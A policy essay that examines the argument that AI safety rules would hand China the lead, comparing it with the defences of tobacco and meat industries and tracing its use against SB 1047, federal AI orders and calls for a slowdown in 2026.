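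Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan would work only if the United States reached superintelligence without provoking an attack, could impose a safety regime on China without unacceptable harm, and wanted such a regime in the first place. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants one, and they warn that an American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

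A lead makes AI safer only if the leader slows down at some point. Hawks who defend the race on safety grounds therefore need a way to tell when to slow down and someone with the power to make it happen. Testing, disclosure and the authority to order a delay would all help, but these are the kinds of rules that the race argument is used to oppose.

### Divided countries and spare months

The models treat each country as a single decision-maker. But a company keeps much of the profit from leading and bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may race even when its country would be better off if it didn't. Some executives nevertheless express the preferences of players in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and Amodei said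 he would prefer that too. An American law could give American companies this assurance about each other, but not about Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek.

The worked example also assumes that both governments have the same estimate of p. Suppose Washington thinks it is 10% and Beijing thinks it is 3%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it should race too, although it would much prefer that both hold back. Persuading Americans of the danger would then change nothing unless Chinese officials were also persuaded.

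Real policies also allow for half-measures. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed between a standstill and a full race while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The results fall into three bands much like those in the worked example. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and a joint slower pace are stable, and at high risk only the slower pace is. At the paper's profit rates, speeding up safety research from half to nine-tenths of the top speed of AI development lowers both risk thresholds between the bands by four-fifths. A government can pay for that research without anyone else's agreement. But a joint slower pace is harder to keep if firms can hide their newest models for a while.

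The leader in the model sometimes waits for the follower to catch up, but only if safety research is not too far behind. Both then move at the speed of safety research. In one case, with the risk just under the upper limit, the leader lost about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing temporarily when its rival never slowed.

A lead also changes the worked example. If America is ahead and a short delay would only bring it level, it loses 5 by holding back instead of 15, and the threshold for holding back alone drops from 15% to 5%. With a lead of seven or eight months, this applies to a delay of a few months but not to a year's halt. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause is its only chance to win. This makes pausing riskier for the leader, but the leader still does best to pause because it will probably win anyway.

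### What a campaigner has to show

Most rules that legislators debate would slow developers only slightly, if at all. Suppose that China races regardless and that the two countries are level. On the original numbers, a rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point raises the payoff by 1, and falling behind lowers it by 15. The rule is therefore worth having if it raises the chance of falling behind by less than 6.7 percentage points. Its supporters have to show that it would make American AI safer with little delay, but not that China will copy it.

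Supporters of a long halt have a harder task. If they want America to stop alone, they must show that American developers add enough danger, even while Chinese developers carry on, to outweigh the harm of coming second. If they think the danger is serious but smaller than that, they need good evidence that Beijing would stop too and that each side would find out quickly if the other started again.

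## What tobacco and animal agriculture could and could not say in their defence

Cigarette makers and pig farmers mostly could not answer their critics by pointing to competition with a rival great power. But both industries have appealed to national security when they could, and tobacco companies now make an argument about China much like the one used against AI rules.

### The ordinary defence of tobacco

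Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, sorted the arguments that tobacco companies had used against taxes and marketing limits, drawing on 65 papers about the industry. The most common argument, found in 21 of the papers, was that the government was being unreasonable or unaccountable. Smuggling came up in 14, lost tax revenue in 11, the "nanny state" in 11, and lost sales or jobs in the wider economy in 10. The claim that the scientific evidence was too weak appeared in six. None of the listed arguments concerns military power or a rival state. The papers covered only tax and marketing, mostly in rich countries, and none is later than 2013, so a security argument may have turned up elsewhere, but it was evidently not common.

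Campaigners could test many of the tobacco and animal agriculture industries' claims fairly soon. A finance ministry that raises the cigarette tax finds out within a year or two whether revenue has fallen. A forecast about who will lead in AI takes longer to check, and a legislator who believes the forecast will not want to test it.

Tobacco lobbyists also could not get around the fact that a smoking ban works even if only one country adopts it. When Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004, Irish bar staff breathed cleaner air whatever drinkers did in Germany. A smoker in Ohio who quits lowers his risk of lung cancer even if nobody in China quits. A country that acts alone gets nearly all the benefit and mainly gives up some of its tobacco companies' sales.

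The American government did use its power abroad to promote those sales. In the 1980s it threatened trade sanctions under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act to open Asian markets to American cigarettes. From 1986 onwards, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea agreed to remove most of their barriers, largely because of the US Trade Representative's efforts, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia* found that the American share of those markets then rose sharply. After letters from Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina and the start of sanctions proceedings, South Korea's imports of American cigarettes increased ninefold in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Exporting Death'*.

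In this case, the US government backed the competitiveness argument. The countries it pressured were American allies, and the Mail & Guardian traces the campaign to a record trade deficit of $123 billion in 1984. Nobody suggested that Japan would become a military threat if its smokers kept buying Japanese brands.

Thailand's resistance shows that a country can still do much to restrict tobacco after losing a trade ruling. In 1990, an international trade panel ruled that Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes was illegal but that it could restrict cigarettes in other ways, according to CorpWatch's *Tobacco's Impact on the International Community*. Thailand went on to ban all cigarette advertising by both foreign and domestic companies.

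### Cigarettes in war and cold war

During both world wars, the American military supplied soldiers with cigarettes. In 1941 President Roosevelt declared tobacco an essential crop and told draft boards to defer growers where they could, according to Blondia's essay on cigarettes and the war. A 1943 appeal to tobacco workers, held by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, described the more than $250 million in taxes that tobacco had raised in 1942 as "money to build a mighty force to crush the Axis". Such claims sold cigarettes and won privileges for growers, but they had little to do with defeating health rules because hardly anyone was proposing any.

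By the time campaigners did propose rules, the military argument had begun to turn against the industry. Three days after the Surgeon General's January 1964 report condemned smoking, the Navy's surgeon general announced that the Navy would no longer promote it, according to Navy Medicine. Cigarettes stayed in rations until 1975, and the industry largely blocked attempts between 1985 and 2001 to raise their price in military stores. But HHS's *Tobacco Control Efforts in the Department of Defense* describes how evidence that smoking makes troops less ready to fight eventually led to stricter rules.

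The tobacco industry came closer to a great-power argument after 1945. *Smoking as Statecraft* (Sarah Milov, 2016) documents how Tobacco Associates, a group of growers and exporters, lobbied to include tobacco in the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. About $1 billion of the $13 billion in goods shipped to Europe was tobacco, according to a passage by the historian Robert Proctor quoted on the book site Babelio. In 1948 Congressman John Flannagan of Virginia said that the gifts would help hold back ideologies hostile to democracy.

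Flannagan, though, was asking for a subsidy and had no rule to oppose. The industry itself also did not use his argument for long. Bollow (2024), in *Tobacco Détente*, shows that from 1964 American companies courted the Soviet bloc as a new market, as health warnings threatened sales at home. In 1966 J.C. Peele, an anti-communist doctor in North Carolina, circulated a petition to stop American companies from buying communist goods, after reports that R.J. Reynolds was buying Yugoslav tobacco. The companies prevailed, and by 1977 Philip Morris had licensed the Soviet tobacco monopoly to make Marlboros. However, selling cigarettes to a rival is much easier to defend than selling it advanced chips.

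### Chinese vapes

An American company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette. By November 2025 the agency had authorised 39 e-cigarettes out of more than 26 million applications. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers sold vast numbers of e-cigarettes in America without approval. Tobacco companies and the market research firm Euromonitor put the illegal share of American vape sales at 70% or more.

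Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas argued that the FDA should let more American products onto the market "to combat Chinese influence", in a letter his office published as *Cotton to FDA* (2025). The Arizona Daily Star reported that tobacco executives made a similar case to President Trump at a meeting in May 2026. That month the FDA said it would tolerate some unauthorised products while their applications were pending. The argument about China may not have been decisive. Reynolds American had given $5 million to a political group aligned with Trump just before the meeting, and Trump already thought that vapes helped him with young men. The Partnership to End Addiction, a charity critical of the change, says there is no definitive evidence that the donation or the lobbying caused the change.

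Two subsidiaries of Altria, the American maker of Marlboro, have since made the argument in court. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026) asks a federal court in Texas to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on applications. The law gives the agency 180 days to decide, but some of the companies' applications had waited more than 2,270 days. The companies say they don't object to strict review itself, only to a system that holds back firms that obey it while Chinese firms ignore it.

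That is nearly identical to the unilateral-handicap objection, and it has some force. It should worry anyone who wants governments to license AI models, because a statutory deadline did not prevent a six-year wait. Still, the Chinese vapes do their harm in the United States, where officials can seize them, and in September 2025 the FDA announced the seizure of 4.7 million units. Customs officers cannot reach a Chinese laboratory that trains a dangerous model in China. Teenage vaping, which the rules were partly meant to address, also fell despite the illegal trade. The number of American teenagers who vape dropped from a peak of more than six million in 2019 to about 1.4 million in 2025, though other causes may have contributed.

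Some politicians have gone further and claimed a danger to the country. In February 2026 sixteen senators wrote, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Tim Scott (2026), that the proceeds might be paying for Chinese military projects and that internet-connected vapes sold near bases could steal data. They asked for tougher enforcement, not looser rules. In 2017 Philip Morris International had combined a security warning with an argument against strict rules, naming criminals and terrorists as the threat. Firestone (2017), in *Testimony of Marc Firestone*, told a US government commission that cigarette smuggling threatened national security and that excessive taxes and regulation encouraged it.

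### Meat as a strategic supply

Farmers have a better claim to national importance than cigarette makers, because people have to eat. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry, covers food and livestock, and the Department of Agriculture's *Agriculture Priorities and Allocations System* sets out how the department may use it. The farmers' claim is closer to the energy-security argument than to the race argument, because it concerns domestic supply, and a shortage would hurt Americans even if no rival existed.

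The meat industry used this claim in April 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading through slaughterhouses and local health officials were pressing plants to close. According to a House subcommittee staff report described in FERN's *Meatpackers drafted Trump order on meat plants during Covid-19*, the heads of Smithfield and Tyson Foods came up with the idea of an executive order under the Act on 11 April. ProPublica's *Emails Show the Meatpacking Industry Drafted an Executive Order* revealed that the industry's trade group sent a draft to the Department of Agriculture a week before the president acted. One executive wanted the president to reinforce the industry's "patriotic duty" to produce food. Tyson's head warned publicly that the supply chain was about to lose millions of pounds of meat.

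Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (Federal Register, 2020) on 28 April. It gave the Secretary of Agriculture the president's powers under the Act, with instructions to keep meat and poultry plants running. It did not automatically override state and local health authorities. Many companies behaved as if it did, according to the summary of the report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Meatpackers Drafted Trump Order On Meat Plants During Covid-19*.

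*Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, concluded that the meat supply had never really been at risk. Its title comes from a poultry lobbyist's message. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Terrible COVID Pandemic Exec Order on Meat Plants* adds that exports to China had reached a record. Some shops did run short that spring, so the companies had not invented the problem, but record exports are hard to reconcile with a national emergency. In Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022), Smithfield replied that it had spent more than $900 million on protecting workers and that it was proper to share its concerns with officials.

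Smithfield has belonged to a Chinese company since 2013, but that made no difference to the order because the aim was to keep the plants in Iowa and South Dakota running. The president signed it seventeen days after the executives had the idea, which shows how quickly a security argument can succeed when the industry has a text ready.

### Britain's sow-stall ban

A sow stall is a metal cage so narrow that a pregnant pig cannot turn round. Britain decided in 1991 to ban stalls and gave farmers until the start of 1999 to replace them. Most of its European competitors could keep using them until 2013. British pig farmers still cite the aftermath of the ban as a warning against acting alone.

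The raw figures support them. The United Kingdom had about eight million pigs in 1998 and fewer than five million ten years later. Imports grew until they supplied roughly half of the pork, bacon and ham that people ate. Much of the imported meat came from farms that still used stalls, which is an example of leakage, where a country bans a farming practice but keeps buying meat produced that way.

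British pig farmers had several other problems besides the ban. Pig prices collapsed across Europe in 1998, just as the last of them had to pay for new housing. The pound had risen by about a quarter since 1996, enough by itself to cut the British price of Danish pork from £1 a kilogram to 80p. Group housing probably added a few pence per kilogram at most to British farmers' costs. Safety rules that followed the BSE epidemic in cattle also raised their costs, swine fever broke out in 2000, and foot-and-mouth disease closed export markets in 2001.

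The herd stayed at around five million after the rest of the European Union adopted a similar rule in 2013. If the ban had been the main cause of the decline, the herd might have recovered then. This evidence is imperfect because the European rule still allows stalls for the first four weeks of pregnancy, and farmers who sell up seldom return. The most likely explanation is that the ban put some farms that were already losing money out of business and caused a minority of the decline.

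The ban's benefit depends on that share. For example, of 100 sows in stalls before the ban, the strong pound and low prices might have moved 20 abroad anyway, and the ban might have moved 20 more. The ban would then have freed 60 of the 80 sows that would otherwise have stayed in British stalls, and leakage would have cancelled a quarter of the possible benefit. The true loss was probably smaller than in this example, since some Danish farmers gave up stalls to satisfy British supermarkets. A country can also apply its standard to imports, as California's Proposition 12 does for pork.

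### What the foreigner's refusal costs

In each of these cases, a foreign producer that ignores the rule can take sales from domestic producers. People who make the race argument also claim that a foreign AI developer's refusal to follow the rule endangers the country and cancels the rule's benefit, since an AI catastrophe that began in China would reach other countries too.

| Rule | What the country loses if foreigners ignore it | Whether the rule still protects |
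|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in workplaces | Almost nothing | Yes, fully |
| Approval of vapes before sale | Sales by firms that obey | Yes, as far as officials keep illegal products out |
| Ban on sow stalls | Sales and some farms | Pigs at home, but not those raised abroad for the same shops |
| Long halt on frontier AI | Military and economic power, opponents say | No, opponents say, if a rival builds the same systems |

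The claim that restraint puts a country in danger is separate from the claim that foreign competitors cancel its benefit, and pig farmers could make only the second. Pork from Denmark and the Netherlands replaced British pork and cancelled part of the benefit of the stall ban, but no one thought eating it made Britain less safe. With AI, competitors would also cancel only part of the benefit if, as in the earlier worked example, each country that races adds its own share of the risk.

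Neither claim applies to some AI rules. A law that stops companies from offering romantic chatbots to children works much like a smoking ban, because it protects children in the country that passes it, whatever China permits. If those children can download a Chinese model that does the same thing, regulators face the same problem the FDA has with vapes, and the remedy is better enforcement.

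## How the China argument has been used against particular AI rules

Technology companies were using the China argument in Congress by 2018, before vape makers took it up and several years before anyone proposed a safety rule for frontier models.

### How the story of a race began

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once, and the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that likened the AI contest to the space race. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited in Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

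Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition to argue against regulation when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who lived under different rules. Two years earlier, Facebook had been courting the Chinese government. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years after his testimony, but it hadn't passed one before either, so his warning can't explain much of its inaction.

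The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the idea government backing. In its 2021 final report, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the commission warned that without action America would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". It called for more research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. No safety rule was at stake, but the commission also treated delay in adopting AI as a danger in itself, which gives opponents of a safety rule most of the argument they need.

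Schmidt had changed his mind about China. Northrop (2022) recounts in *The Bridge Builder* that Schmidt once thought American internet companies should operate there, and that he wanted Google to stay even after a major cyberattack in 2009. Much of his later influence came from his combined roles as a technologist, a former chief executive and the head of a government commission. Few of the officials listening to him knew enough about AI to check his forecasts. In 2023 he also founded a company that makes military drones. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he urged the United States to preserve its lead but also wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities while they compete.

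### What a record of lobbying can prove

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) traced how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to advance its policies. Liu's account of the research, published in Transformer, is a history that uses documents and interviews to compare advertisements, white papers and testimony with the contracts, appointments and rules that the speakers wanted. Companies cited China in support of very different goals. Palantir and Scale AI sought military contracts, Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Nvidia looser ones, and several companies wanted fewer rules for AI.

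Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is more plausible for superintelligence, which China's "AI Plus" initiative never mentions, than for the whole rivalry, where it would be too strong because China's 2017 plan openly aimed at world leadership. Not all the Americans who promoted the story were trying to avoid regulation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Liu discloses.

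A history like this can show who used an argument, when they used it and what they stood to gain, but not what a legislator would have done without hearing it. It also cannot reliably separate people who believe the argument from those who find it convenient. Many probably do both, and Liu allows that some advocates are sincere.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has offered more direct evidence. According to Responsible Statecraft, he says that officials in Washington who favour regulating AI start talking about the need to "beat the Chinese" once he brings up China. But he is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness.

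*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of recurring themes in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found a similar pattern. Industry witnesses often linked American values to lightly regulated AI, and several senators then made the same link. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned against adopting China's regulations, a warning that made regulation itself sound Chinese. But senators ask most of their questions after the witnesses have spoken, so the order in which people mentioned China is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

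A decision-maker who cites China as the reason at the time provides better evidence. By that standard, the best-known defeat of an AI safety bill is a poor example of the race argument's power.

### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced, was the first American proposal to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It applied to the largest and most expensive models. Developers would have had to adopt written protocols to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm, such as by helping people make biological or nuclear weapons. They would also have had to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also set duties for companies that supplied the computing power.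 The state's attorney general would have enforced the law, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that asked Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The opponents Fortune (2024) described also had many objections unrelated to China. They thought that the bill was vague, that it should have regulated the uses of models instead of the models themselves, and that it would expose developers to lawsuits over what customers did. They also feared it would hurt start-ups and developers who publish their models' weights. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, attacked the Andreessen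 Horowitz campaign as misleading but accepted that some critics of the bill had argued in good faith.

OpenAI's case was more careful than the website's. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks and that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". This is the letter's only mention of China by name. Kwon also applied the competitiveness argument to California itself, warning that companies and engineers might leave the state.

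Kwon's argument was about who should write the rule. A federal law with the same provisions would slow OpenAI as much as a Californian one, apart from the trouble of complying with several states' laws at once. Congress had passed no such law, and the three federal bills Kwon said OpenAI supported concerned a government AI safety institute, access to research resources and AI education. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill.

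Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and so could give the public false confidence. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky. He did not mention China, and he rejected the main claim in OpenAI's letter, writing that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national-security implications.

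Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, did not believe at all that Governor Newsom had found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were a more likely explanation for the veto. Newsom had given that view some support earlier in the month, when he told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Democrats were also divided over the bill. A letter from House Science Committee Democrats lists eight Californian members of Congress who had written to Newsom about it, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

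Most of these pressures concerned companies and investment in California. Responsible Statecraft observed that opponents of SB 1047 relied widely on conventional economic arguments, and that appeals to national security seemed more effective in Washington. That makes sense, since a governor is responsible for his state's economy but not for national defence. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

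### The AI Action Plan and copyright

By 2025 politicians of both parties in Washington were talking about a race with China. Abiri cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That September Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

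OpenAI had already used the China argument in March 2025, when it sent the Trump administration its suggestions for what became the *AI Action Plan*. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on the text and images that developers use to train models.

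In its copyright request, OpenAI used the China argument against a rule that protects authors, artists and publishers, not one meant to prevent catastrophe. Its reasoning was still a form of the unilateral-handicap objection, that American developers would have to respect a limit Chinese developers could ignore. The objection has some force where owners refuse to license their work at any price, but where they are willing to sell, the burden is mainly a cost. American developers would have the same complaint if a friendly country let its companies train on anything they liked, which suggests that much of OpenAI's argument was about competitiveness in general rather than China in particular.

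The administration's plan, published in July 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. Much of this matched OpenAI's requests, but Trump needed little persuading, having revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI wrote. The plan did not cover copyright, so the appeal to China evidently did not win OpenAI everything it asked for, even from a sympathetic government.

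The plan may also have weakened the case for safety in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to its opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it illustrates how the race argument could help make its own premise about China true.

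### Advertising and election money

Companies have also taken the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Responsible Statecraft put Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million by 2024. In 2025 the group ran more advertisements about the AI race on Facebook and television. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Because this argument was against state laws in general, the group did not have to show that any particular law would delay a frontier model.

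In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its first target among lawmakers who supported AI regulation was Alex Bores, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (2025). Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

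Spending on this scale makes it harder to measure the effect of the argument itself. A legislator who drops a bill after a super PAC attacks a colleague may be worried about China or about facing $10 million of hostile advertising. The spending shows only that the donors expected the campaign as a whole to work.

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of the race argument affecting a decision came in May 2026, and the evidence is the president's own explanation. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. The White House then drafted an executive order to have the government examine the most advanced models before release.

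Technology executives were due to attend the signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand, Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. He told journalists that he disliked parts of the text, that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy for a Senate committee, saw the cancellation as a sign of competing factions within the administration. She thought that testing the most capable models was reasonable, but that a slow review could do real damage to innovation.

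Trump signed an order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It lets the government examine a model's national-security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees to take part. O'Brien (2026) noted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that it was unclear how much the text had changed in those twelve days. The review period was shorter than some in the industry had expected, so officials may have cut it. But the White House had also presented the May version as voluntary, so Trump's objection did not make a compulsory scheme optional. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the signed order an important step.

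Even if every developer took part and waited the full 30 days, the review would use up only about an eighth of an American lead of seven or eight months. Developers could also keep training their next models in the meantime. The argument about China delayed a light rule and may have made it lighter, but did not defeat it. Amodei wanted a much stronger rule, and about a week later he called for compulsory testing and a legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

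That same month, the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that officials had to use export-control law because no AI safety law gave them the power. The ban stopped two leading models outright, which the voluntary review could not do. Trump's concern in May for the American lead did not apply to every restriction, and it seems to have mattered less when his own officials had identified an immediate danger.

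### When the companies asked to slow down

Until the summer of 2026, campaigners could often answer the race argument by pointing out who was funding it. Then people inside the AI companies began to ask for restraint. In July, staff from several rival companies signed a statement urging Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found such agreement striking in an industry full of bitter rivalries (Fortune, 2026).

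Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators and joint limits, and he wanted democratic governments to try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him.

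They still cared about China. Amodei claimed that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the American lead, and he wanted to take seriously the difficulty of checking China's compliance. But he no longer concluded that rivalry with China rules out slowing down at home.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson was milder and wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders, provided that America did not lose its edge over China. Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason.

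China was not the only reason for resistance. Trump's former adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors, and suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, was also suspicious because Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from a rule that kept everyone in their current positions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the developers, thought the dangers were overblown. A bill would probably have stalled that month even without the China argument. Congress was about to leave Washington until after the November election, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

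Johnson and Sacks both told the companies that they could slow down without the government's help. One company could do so alone, but it may lose its customers to an American rival. Amodei had proposed that the companies slow down together, and he warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit production. If the government declined to help, the domestic race that Amodei was trying to end would continue, whatever China did.

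The September dispute suggests that the race argument no longer depends on the leading AI companies. Officials may have learned it partly from industry, but the president kept using it after the heads of most leading American developers had asked for a slowdown. Some in the industry, including Huang, still agreed with him, and a year earlier OpenAI's president had helped launch a super PAC that campaigned on the danger of Chinese superiority. Some commentators, including Leavy, now used the argument against the companies.

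This changes what campaigners have to do. Evidence that Meta or Andreessen Horowitz paid for an advertisement may discredit the advertisement, but it won't persuade a president who is rejecting the advice of the companies he is said to be protecting. Campaigners need to answer the China argument itself when officials sincerely believe that a slowdown would give China the lead. Other officials may be using the rivalry to defend an economic policy built on data centres and AI investment, and they are more likely to respond to voters.

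## Secrecy and legal exemption: health and environmental campaigns against nuclear weapons plants

Everyone involved in the fights over AI rules could read the bills and try the products, but people who lived beside America's nuclear weapons plants often did not know what the plants made. Gerhardstein and Brown report in *The Benefits of Community Medical Monitoring at Nuclear Weapons Production Sites* that many residents of Fernald, Ohio, assumed the local Feed Materials Production Center, which processed uranium for bombs, made animal feed.

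The weapons complex had 14 main facilities in 13 states and more than 100,000 employees, according to *Complex Cleanup* (1991), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. The Department of Energy (DOE) owned the plants and private contractors ran them. The complex existed for the arms race with the Soviet Union. Yet officials rarely had to argue that a particular pollution rule would help Moscow, because secrecy and special legal treatment kept most rules and most critics away from the plants.

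### What a worried neighbour was up against

Under the Atomic Energy Act, disclosing restricted information about nuclear weapons or materials could be a crime. According to EBSCO, officials at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium triggers for bombs, often refused to tell the public about hazards, saying the records were classified. In other cases, officials had no studies to release. In The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*, reporter Karen Dorn Steele recalls asking about illness near Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. Its top radiological safety officer replied that the department had done no studies beyond the site and "wouldn't expect to see anything".

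Neighbours could get little help from other regulators either. DOE and its predecessors set and enforced their own safety standards and justified this by the urgency of the mission, according to Resources for the Future's *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*. Federal workplace inspectors had no authority over the plants, so workers who suspected harm had to complain to the department that ordered the weapons.

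Suing the government was also difficult. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States unless Congress allows it. Congress has allowed many negligence claims since 1946, but not claims about a "discretionary function", which roughly means a decision that calls for policy judgement.

A neighbour could sue the contractor instead, but the government had usually agreed to cover the contractor's losses. This indemnity meant that a successful claim could be paid, but it also gave the contractor little reason to be careful or to settle early. Taxpayers paid about $100 million to defend Hanford's contractors in litigation that lasted 25 years. For injuries from open-air bomb tests, Congress went further in 1984 and replaced the contractors as defendants with the government, which could then claim immunity.

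### A secret that decided a case

The Navy had built 48 earth-covered magazines on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons, near three air facilities. Catholic Action of Hawaii, a peace group, wanted a public study of the danger of a nuclear accident, as federal environmental law requires for major projects with significant effects. But the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it kept nuclear weapons there.

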